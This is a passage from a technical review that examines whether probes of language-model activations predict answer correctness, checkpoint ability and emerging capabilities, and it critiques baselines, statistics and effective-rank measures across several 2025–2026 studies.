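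Untrained copies may be even more useful for model-level prediction, where results can come partly from the models' sizes. A vector of $d$ independent random numbers with variance 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 54 for 2,880 dimensions and 91 for 8,192. Wider models tend to score higher on benchmarks, so the length of the activation vectors could predict scores even if every weight were random. A researcher can measure this effect by computing her statistic on an untrained copy of each model.

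### Sparse autoencoders and stronger baselines

A control can also be too weak because it compares the probe with a weak method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so researchers hoped that probes with features as inputs would need less data and be harder to mislead.

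Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on more than 60 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Their first results were somewhat encouraging. Across tasks and training sizes, probes on 100 selected features beat the best of five ordinary methods 27 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent of the time with fewer than 34 examples. The features also seemed useful for finding flaws in datasets. One feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of about 0.80, but it was detecting whether the text ended with a full stop, as ChatGPT's texts more often did.

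The full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), reversed the earlier conclusion. The sparse-autoencoder probes didn't consistently beat the baselines, and ordinary logistic regression on the activations worked as well even for finding flaws in datasets. Averaging the features across all the tokens of a text, or taking their maximum, improved the sparse-autoencoder probes. But most of the advantage disappeared when logistic regression could also use all the tokens, with learned weights for how much each one counts. Much of the apparent benefit had come from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used a single token.

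## Can activations predict which questions a model will answer correctly?

Item-level prediction has the most data of any kind, because every question put to a model gives another outcome. To get these outcomes, researchers sample several answers to each question and count how many are right. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the sampled answers to question $q$, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat{s}(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k \text{ is correct}]$$

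where the bracketed term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A probe then has to predict $\hat{s}(q)$ before the model has generated anything.

This label is noisy when it is based on few samples. If the model gets a question right 80 per cent of the time, the estimated success rate has a standard deviation of 0.18 with five samples and 0.06 with 50. Many studies instead use a yes-or-no label, which depends on how many right answers they require. With five samples, a question with a true success rate of 40 per cent counts as solved 92 per cent of the time if one right answer is enough, but only 32 per cent of the time if at least three are needed.

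Once the model has answered, the text of the answer can also help predict whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. It also warns that crude grading can create a signal that probes pick up, and that this signal can persist when probes are tested on other datasets. For example, if a grader rejects correct answers in an unusual format, a probe could score well by predicting the format.

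### Mathematics and programming problems

Lugoloobi and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b and six smaller models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also fitted two predictors that use only the question's text. One counts the words, and the other uses the frequency of each word, giving more weight to rare words. They tuned and tested both the same way as the probes.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.845 whether the most common of five answers would be right. Text baselines using word frequencies and word count scored 0.761 and 0.68. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, and word frequencies reached 0.86. The probes usually beat the text baselines, but on MATH, word frequencies alone gave about three quarters of the probe's improvement over chance, and a better text model might give more.

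Users of gpt-oss-20b can set how long it reasons before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC on three mathematics datasets fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, even though the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to read from the activations. The scores for individual datasets give a more mixed picture:

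| Test set | Questions | Probe, low | Probe, high | Word frequencies, low | Word frequencies, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.602 | 0.339 |
| E2H-AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.625 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from the 30 AIME questions, of which the model fails only two at high reasoning. (The 0.286 quoted earlier for AIME comes from another of their tables, also for 30 problems.) Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and on MATH it doesn't fall. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small neural network partly recovers the lost signal, averaging 0.76 at high reasoning. That average also depends on AIME, where the network scored 0.858. On MATH and GSM8K, the network did worse than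 the linear probe.

The drop on E2H-AMC is about 0.10, too large to be sampling error on 2,975 questions, but part of it may arise because the probe has fewer failures to learn from at high reasoning. The model solves 60 per cent of these problems at low reasoning and 84 per cent at high. If the 640 training questions are similar, they include about 250 failures at low reasoning and only about 100 at high. Refitting the low-reasoning probe with about 100 failures would show how much of the drop this difference explains.

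The probes predict this model's failures better than ratings from human students do. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the probes therefore detect difficulty for this particular model, but the comparison can't show this, because a problem that is easy for students could be hard for language models in general.

### Removing the model's output confidence

A probe may also find only what the model's output already shows. If the model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.3, the output alone shows that it is unsure. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much signal is left once output confidence has been removed. The target is the model's loss on each token of ordinary text, rather than whether an answer is correct. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

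For token $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the loss, $p_i$ the probability of the model's favourite token and $\lVert h_i \rVert$ the length of the activation vector. Carmichael first fits a linear regression of the loss on the other two and takes the residual:

$$\epsilon_i = \ell_i - (a + b\,p_i + c\,\lVert h_i \rVert), \qquad y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \epsilon_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

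A linear probe then learns to predict $y_i$, that is, whether the loss was higher than the model's confidence would suggest. The final score is a partial Spearman correlation, which correlates the probe's output with the loss after removing from both whatever $p_i$ and $\lVert h_i \rVert$ can explain. With a single control variable $z$, a partial correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

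Suppose a probe has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss and 0.6 with the model's uncertainty, and the uncertainty has a correlation of 0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation between the probe and the loss, controlling for uncertainty, is then $(0.5 - 0.42)/\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.51} = 0.14$. The probe would therefore add little for someone who can already see the output probabilities.

On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 with these controls. This 44 per cent reduction was the smallest among 14 models; the average was 60 per cent. The remaining correlation also depends on how one defines confidence. GPT-2's fell to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all tokens.

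Carmichael's main claim is that a model's configuration (its number of layers and of attention heads, the units that combine information across tokens) predicts how much signal remains, and its scale doesn't. The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order of operations at eight sizes:

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Remaining correlation |
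| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The 410M and 1.4B models, which both have 24 layers and 16 heads, have by far the lowest scores, although one is more than three times the size of the other. Carmichael gives a p-value of 0.036, because there are 28 ways to pick two sizes out of eight and this pair has the largest gap to the rest. But the two lowest scores always have the largest gap, so the p-value is valid only if one picks the pair before seeing the scores. An alternative is to calculate the chance that two sizes picked at random have the same numbers of layers and heads. This is 1 in 14, because two of the 28 pairs match (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B).

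A second 1.4B model, trained on deduplicated text, scored 0.100. This is better evidence than the p-value because it comes from a separate training run. But scores also vary a lot within a run. Both the 1B and 1.4B models fell below 0.15 partway through training. The 1B model recovered for good, while the 1.4B model recovered temporarily and then fell again. Repeating the training with new random seeds would show whether the low scores come from the configuration. Even then, as Carmichael acknowledges, these models can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count, because no other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads.

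A model's configuration doesn't predict the remainder across developers. Mistral 7B scored 0.313 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093, although they have the same width and the same number of layers and heads. Carmichael attributes the gap to differences in training. The evidence against scale as a predictor is stronger, since Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 0.21 and 0.28.

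The surviving signal may be of little use for catching wrong answers. When the probe and output confidence each flagged 20 per cent of tokens on GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9 per cent of all errors. Replacing the probe with random flagging would have given 13.0 per cent. On fluent false statements from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 on three models, where 0.50 is chance.

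### Confabulation in small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies confabulations, or confident wrong answers. It subtracts what the question's text can predict, rather than subtracting the model's confidence. Many earlier datasets mixed easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a probe could seem to predict errors just by detecting recent dates. Kazei therefore wrote 784 questions, including some about obscure older facts that were probably in the training data but that the model often gets wrong.

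Kazei compared probes on Qwen3-1.7B with four baselines that use only the question. They include word frequencies, features such as length and year, the topic, and a person's judgement of whether the fact is well known. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the probe's standard deviation across the five folds:

| What the probe predicts | Questions | Probe | Best baseline | Difference | Fold spread |
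| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 82.4 | 80.0 | +2.4 | 3.1 |
| Correct or not, older facts only | 296 | 84.8 | 81.8 | +3.0 | 3.8 |
| Correct or not, obscure older facts only | 153 | 80.5 | 83.0 | −2.5 | 6.3 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 89.4 | 82.0 | +7.4 | 1.9 |

The probe scores 82.4 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for always guessing "not correct", but nearly all of that improvement can be obtained from the question. The question-based baseline is a demanding comparison because it uses a person's label of each fact's difficulty. Without that label, the probe leads by 4.5 points across all questions. However, each probe score comes from the best of 29 layers, which slightly favours the probe.

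Kazei argues that refusals should be easier to predict than correctness. The model itself determines whether it refuses, and its final activations produce the first word of the refusal, so they must contain that choice. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct. When asked who was US president from 1909 to 1913, Qwen3-1.7B answered Theodore Roosevelt (it was William Howard Taft) and gave the words of its answer an average probability of about 95 per cent. A model that has learned a wrong association may produce it by the same process as a right one.

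This argument explains why a correctness signal could be missing, but it doesn't rule out predicting correctness from activations. A model is more likely to be wrong about a name that was rare in its training data, and its activations may well reflect how familiar the name is.

Kazei's own results for another model support this. On two public sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than both models and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama refuses far more often than Qwen, and refusals count as not correct, but removing the refusals still left gains of 20.8 and 17.7 points. Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong. That is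 plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways.

Llama 3.2 3B was also among the models with almost no remaining signal in Carmichael's tests, at 0.091. The two results are compatible because Carmichael predicts the loss on ordinary text after removing output confidence, while Kazei predicts correct answers without removing it. Llama's activations could contain a strong signal about factual answers that is also present in its output probabilities. Whether a model has a "correctness signal" therefore depends on what the probe predicts and which simpler predictors it has to beat.

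### Probes on new datasets

If a probe has learned quirks of one dataset, it should fail on another. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other kinds of question. Their probe needs no tuned weights. It averages the activations over the questions the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and over those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and scores a new question by how far it lies along the line between the two averages:

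$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint. They chose the layer on 10,000 TriviaQA questions that they used for nothing else. For comparison, they fitted a classifier to text embeddings of the questions from an OpenAI model, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The AUROCs ranged as follows across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters:

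| Test questions | Probe | Text embeddings | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
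| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The embeddings did better than the probe on new TriviaQA questions for five of the six models, but the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on four other datasets. So a text classifier that does better on familiar kinds of questions can still be the worse choice for other kinds.

The probes were close to useless on GSM8K, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as a sign that factual recall and mathematical reasoning have separate signals. But the same probes worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so mathematics alone can't explain the failure. The difference may be whether the model needs several steps to get the answer. Success on GSM8K is somewhat predictable, since probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself scored 0.63 to 0.77 there.

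Transfer between mathematics datasets works better, though not reliably. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, training a probe on GSM8K instead of MATH lowered its score on MATH only from 0.846 to 0.794 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but from 0.850 to 0.540 for gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which uses a small neural network to decide when a model should stop working on a problem, reports good transfer between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a much harder set of competition problems.

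A probe that transfers well to other datasets has learned something more general than one dataset's quirks, but it could still be detecting a property of the questions. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the probe gave its highest scores to questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Almost any language model would know their birth years, and a probe that detects how famous someone is would work on many factual datasets.

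### Two models that fail on different questions

A successful probe may therefore detect something specific to the model, such as whether it has stored a particular fact, or it may detect how hard the question is for language models generally. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports the second possibility. In that paper, a language model trained to predict whether many models would answer correctly was at least as accurate for the other models as for itself.

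Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) test the explanations directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They run the same questions through two models and train two probes to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. One probe uses the first model's activations, and the other uses the second model's. They use Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

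On all the test questions together, a model's own activations had little or no advantage. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematics problems. A probe could therefore do well by predicting whether the other model would be right. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with these results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
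| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A right | 60 | 10 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 20 |

Using B's results to predict A's gives an AUROC of 0.76, although they contain nothing specific to A. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, this prediction is always wrong, so its AUROC is 0. If the models are equally able, a measure of how hard each question is for both would score about 0.5 on those 20, because it doesn't indicate which model will succeed. Scoring higher requires information specific to A or B.

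Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the training questions but scored them only on test questions where the two models disagreed. (Training only on questions where the models disagreed would let a probe predict A's success by predicting B's and reversing the answer.) On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its success about 5 per cent better than the other model's did, and they did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage grew in the deeper layers. On mathematics problems, there was no advantage at any depth.

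The factual result is good evidence that activations contain model-specific information. Each model's own activations were the best predictor of its success, whereas if one model simply had better representations of every question, its activations would have been the best predictor for all three models. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because any information in B's activations about B's own success makes B's probe worse on these particular questions, and the gap partly reflects that. Reading a third model's activations on the same questions would probably be a fairer comparison.

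The result for mathematics makes sense if success depends on steps the model hasn't taken when the prompt ends. By then it may already have retrieved a birth year, but it can't have finished a long calculation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found a similar pattern in a task about tracking an ant's moves on a grid. A probe that predicted whether a stated final position was right scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down.

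So the strong scores on MATH probably reflect mostly how hard the problems are for language models of this kind. Such a probe is still useful for sending hard problems to a stronger model, but less useful for choosing between models of similar strength, where the gains come from questions that one solves and another doesn't. On MATH, the router that Lugoloobi and colleagues built from probes reached at most 93.1 per cent accuracy. Routing with perfect knowledge of which models would succeed would have reached 95.7 per cent at less than a quarter of the cost.

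## Can activations show how capable a model or checkpoint is?

Developers can average a probe's predictions over many questions to estimate a model's score and follow its progress during training. The probe saves them time only if it works on checkpoints that didn't exist when they fitted it.

### From an early checkpoint to later ones

Liu and colleagues tested this on OLMo3-7B with six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They sampled eight answers to each question and used the share of correct answers, or pass rate, as the label. Their main probe, the submodel probe, is a small transformer that reads the language model's activations at every layer and token:

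$$Z^{(k)} = \text{Layer}^{(k)}\left(Z^{(k-1)} + W^{(k)} H^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(k)}$ is the language model's activations at layer $k$, $W^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix that converts them to the probe's width, and $Z^{(k)}$ is the probe's own activations. The probe converts its last vector into a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises the squared difference between this number and the pass rate.

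Liu and colleagues compared it with three other predictors. Their linear probe fits a separate regression at each layer and averages the predictions. Their LoRA probe adds a small set of trainable weights to the language model and trains them to output the pass rate. The last predictor uses only the model's loss on the prompt. The table shows AUROCs for the checkpoint at 800,000 training steps, where a question counts as solved if at least half of the sampled answers were right:

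| Benchmark | Test questions | Loss | Linear | LoRA | Submodel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge) | about 14,000 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | about 1,300 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 500 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| BBH (reasoning) | about 1,400 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
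| MBPP (programming) | 250 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The linear probe was near chance on mathematics. Liu and colleagues probably go too far in concluding from this that the link between activations and success is highly non-linear. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached about 0.85 on MATH with linear probes, though on other models. They tuned the layer and the regularization penalty, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged over all layers and don't mention a penalty. Without one, their linear probe could have overfit badly on the 6,000 MATH training questions.

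The comparison also lacks a text baseline, such as the same small transformer with only the question's text as input.

The HumanEval AUROC of 0.92 is very uncertain. All the HumanEval scores for this checkpoint are consistent with a test set that has 15 questions on one side of the pass-rate threshold and 49 on the other. That split would give a standard error between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on which side has 15, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to nearly 1. The same probe scored 0.82 on these questions when Liu and colleagues applied it to the checkpoint at 1,000,000 steps.

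They then tested whether a probe fitted on one checkpoint still works on later ones. A submodel probe fitted at 200,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. The LoRA probe's fell from 0.67 to 0.57, perhaps because its added weights work well only with the model weights they were trained with. On Apertus-8B, another open model, the submodel probe's AUROC also fell only slightly, from 0.78 on the checkpoint used for fitting to 0.74 on the last one, more than two million steps later.

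### Does a good ranking give a good score?

If a model improves evenly on all the questions but the probe's predictions stay the same, AUROC can stay high because it depends only on the order of the predictions. The estimated score, however, becomes less and less accurate.

One of Liu and colleagues' own experiments shows this happening. They damaged the 800,000-step checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 times the weights' typical size:

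| Checkpoint | True average pass rate | Probe's estimate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| Noise 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The true score fell by 0.205 and the estimate by only 0.060, yet AUROC hardly changed. Liu and colleagues see the probe as a warning signal for serious damage that takes little compute, which is reasonable because the estimate fell both times. But someone who relied on the size of the drop would think the model had lost an eighth of its ability when it had lost two fifths.

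The probe probably missed most of the drop because its training data came from a single checkpoint. The thousands of questions in that data let the probe learn what distinguishes solved questions from failed ones, but it can't learn what distinguishes a good checkpoint from a bad one without examples of both. Fitting one probe to several checkpoints, including some bad ones, might help.

The same problem seems to arise in ordinary training. A probe fitted to Apertus-8B at 1,194,000 steps had an AUROC of 0.744 on that checkpoint and 0.750 on the final one, but its mean squared error rose from 0.082 to 0.160. Part of the increase arises because the final checkpoint is harder to predict, as a probe fitted to it still had an error of 0.109. The remaining 0.051 comes from using the old probe. If the old probe's predictions were too low by the same amount on every question, that amount would be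 $\sqrt{0.051} \approx 0.23$, and the predicted benchmark score would be 23 percentage points too low. Liu and colleagues don't report average predictions for Apertus, so the true bias could be much smaller.

Instead of using a probe, a developer could assume that each question's pass rate hasn't changed since she last measured it. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 50 of 100 questions, and a later one solves 60, including 45 of the original 50. Using the old results to predict the new ones gives an AUROC of 0.81, which is higher than most of the scores above. Yet this prediction uses no information about the later checkpoint and misses the improvement from 50 to 60.

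Liu and colleagues don't report this baseline for later checkpoints, so their transfer results don't show that the probe detects progress. They take the results as evidence that the relation between activations and success stays the same throughout training. A simpler explanation is that the probe has learned to recognise hard questions, which remain hard at later checkpoints.

In the noise experiment, a baseline that assumes the overall score stays at the measured 0.498 has errors of 0.039 and 0.205 on the two damaged checkpoints. The probe's errors are 0.045 and 0.163. The probe's estimate was already 0.018 too high on the undamaged checkpoint, and subtracting this known bias reduces its errors to 0.027 and 0.145. The corrected probe is therefore more accurate than the baseline on both checkpoints, but not by much.

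The baseline matters even more in practice, because Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could fit the probe directly to the questions they want to monitor. The probe could then memorise each question's old pass rate and do exactly as well as carrying it forward. A good test would compute out-of-sample R² with the old pass rates in place of the constant guess:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i^{\text{new}} - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i^{\text{new}} - y_i^{\text{old}})^2}$$

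This is above zero only if the probe adds something to what the developer already knew.

Another way to save compute is to test each checkpoint on a random sample of the questions. Liu and colleagues compared the probe with a 2 per cent sample, which takes about as much compute if the developer spreads the probe's set-up over 50 evaluations. On MMLU, the probe's estimate was off by 0.016 and the sample's by 0.032. They report that the probe was more accurate overall, but 2 per cent of HumanEval is a single question, so the sample was unlikely to be accurate on the small benchmarks. Sampling error also doesn't grow as training continues, while the probe's error may, and a comparison at one checkpoint can't show this difference. A developer could combine the two methods by testing a few hundred questions at each checkpoint and using the results to correct the probe's average.

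Setting up the probe for the base model took 8.4 hours, including 5.9 hours to sample answers, so the probe saves time overall only from the twelfth checkpoint onwards.

### Abilities the model has not yet shown

If no checkpoint has ever solved a task, all the pass rates are zero, so there is no variation to fit. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for earlier signs of capability by training probes to predict the right answer rather than whether the model will give it.

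Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Billa saved between 117 and 256 checkpoints per model and counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more for three checkpoints in a row. At each checkpoint of the five smaller models, Billa used logistic regression to predict each token of the correct answer from the last layer's activations.

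At the last checkpoint before a model learned a task, the probe always had a higher score than the model. Here are some of the results at the middle level of difficulty, in per cent:

| Task | Parameters | Model: whole answers right | Probe: tokens right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 405,000 | 43 | 75 |
| Multiplication | 405,000 | 44 | 76 |
| Reversing five digits | 7.4 million | 0 | 70 |
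| Comparing two numbers | 7.4 million | 49 | 97 |

Billa notes that the two columns measure different things, and for addition and multiplication this may explain the whole gap. The answers to these problems have up to three digits. A model that gets each digit right 75 per cent of the time, independently, gets $0.75^3 = 42$ per cent of three-digit answers right. So the model's digits may have been about as accurate as the probe's. Scoring the model's answers token by token would show whether they were.

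The difference in scoring can't fully explain the result for reversing digits. If errors were independent, 70 per cent accuracy on each of five digits would make 17 per cent of whole answers correct ($0.7^5$), but the model got none right. However, the probe may have learned part of the task itself, as in He and colleagues' number comparisons. Billa acknowledges this problem and notes that probes for comparing numbers score highly even when the model's weights are random. The other tasks also need to be tested with random weights.

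The 50 per cent threshold is also a poor definition of learning for some tasks. Parity has two possible answers, so a model that always answered "odd" would be right about half the time. Always answering "greater" would do almost as well when comparing two numbers with two or more digits. The model may therefore count as having learned these tasks when it has only learned what an answer looks like.

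### Information that does not reach the answer

A probe that clearly does better than the model doesn't reliably show that the model will soon do better too, because the model still has to turn the information the probe finds into an answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this step in six open models, each before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

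In the main task, the models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Linear probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and they often favored "AI" more strongly for the human texts than for the AI texts.

A tendency to answer "human" too often can't explain a reversed order. Laubrock uses signal detection theory, which separates such a bias from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds apart:

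$$d' = z(\text{AI texts called AI}) - z(\text{human texts called AI})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that labels 70 per cent of AI texts and 30 per cent of human texts "AI" has a $d'$ of 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05. If it becomes less likely to label any text "AI", both proportions fall, but $d'$ can stay the same. A negative $d'$ means that the model labels human texts "AI" more often than AI texts. In a pilot test, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14 per cent of its own messages "AI", but its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, so its errors came largely from a bias against answering "AI". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, which means that it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than AI messages.

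Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. To find out where this change happened, Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints of the same model from before and after a stage of post-training. A transformer computes its answer at the end of the prompt, so information about the text has to reach the later positions through attention. From the middle layers onwards, swapping the activations at positions after the text transferred the change in the answers, and swapping the activations of the text itself did not. Post-training had therefore mostly changed how the model used its representation of the text. (Laubrock could trace this in only two models, and in one of them the text's own activations also mattered in earlier layers.)

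Post-training can also improve how well a model uses the information in its activations. Probes judged whether statements with a negation were true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

A probe for the right answer would therefore have overestimated many of these models and missed much of the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. Its success also doesn't depend on anything special about the models, since classifiers that used only short word sequences separated human from AI texts well too. A probe trained to predict when the model itself succeeds, like those of Liu and colleagues, has the right target. But it has to find some sign in the activations of how the model will use the information, and post-training can change that while leaving the rest of the activations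 much the same.

### Effective rank

Some researchers have looked for a property of the activations that measures ability without any probe or labels. One candidate is the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the activations really use. A researcher runs a set of prompts through the model and computes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting activation vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

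$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the effective rank is 2.6.

*RankMe* (2022) proposed measuring effective rank in models that learn from unlabelled data. Such training can fail by squeezing the representations into a few dimensions, which lowers their effective rank. The paper reports that effective rank predicts how well the representations will work on new datasets, and proposes using it to choose training settings without labels.

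Billa computed the effective rank separately for each task during training. It fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, to about 2 for modular arithmetic at every model size, and then recovered. The models learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication later. Billa reports that the lowest rank came before the ability in every one of these hard tasks at every size, and calls it a reliable precursor. (One of the paper's own tables gives 89 per cent for two of the sizes.)

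This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Billa classified the tasks as easy or hard according to when the models learned them, and the drop happened early in every case. Anything early in training will come before a task that the model learns late. For example, the learning rate finished its initial increase at step 1,000, and no model learned a hard task at the middle level of difficulty before step 2,600, so the end of this increase came before those tasks as reliably as the drop did.

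A useful precursor should also be absent in models that never gain the ability. Billa tested two Pythia models on logical deduction problems, and effective rank was lowest at step 32 in both. The larger model, with 2.8 billion parameters, answered none correctly up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000. The smaller one, with 410 million, peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent. The drop in rank therefore appeared both in the model that gained the ability and in the one that didn't.

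Effective rank also failed to predict the order in which the models learned tasks of similar difficulty. A higher rank didn't mean a better model, either. In the larger Pythia model, the rank on the deduction prompts slowly fell for most of training while accuracy rose. This doesn't contradict the results of *RankMe*, which compared finished models, but it makes effective rank a poor way to monitor a language model during training. Yang and Park similarly found that an effective number of dimensions hardly predicted the results of fine-tuning.

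### Ten thousand image classifiers

Testing a measure on only a few language models can't establish whether it predicts ability in general. Small image classifiers take much less compute to train, so researchers have tested similar measures on thousands of them. They usually try to predict the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on new ones.

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) used margins at several layers to predict the generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy. A margin measures how far an image's activations are from the point where the network's decision would change. The margins correlated very strongly with the gap on two image datasets. A year later, the same four researchers and a new co-author pointed out that the networks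 had not varied in depth, that some had much higher training error than others, and that some of the measure's parameters had to be learned from the set of networks.

That later study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), trained more than 10,000 networks and tested 40 measures. Networks in the main set differed in seven settings, such as depth, width, batch size and learning rate. Each setting had three possible values, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. All the networks were trained to the same low training loss, because differences in that loss could otherwise have helped predict the gap.

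For each measure, they computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. They then computed it again only among networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings:

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A measure that detects only depth | 0.36 | 0.11 |
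| Path norm (based on the size of the weights) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Spectral bound (from learning theory) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap plus random noise (standard deviation 0.02) | 0.71 | 0.49 |

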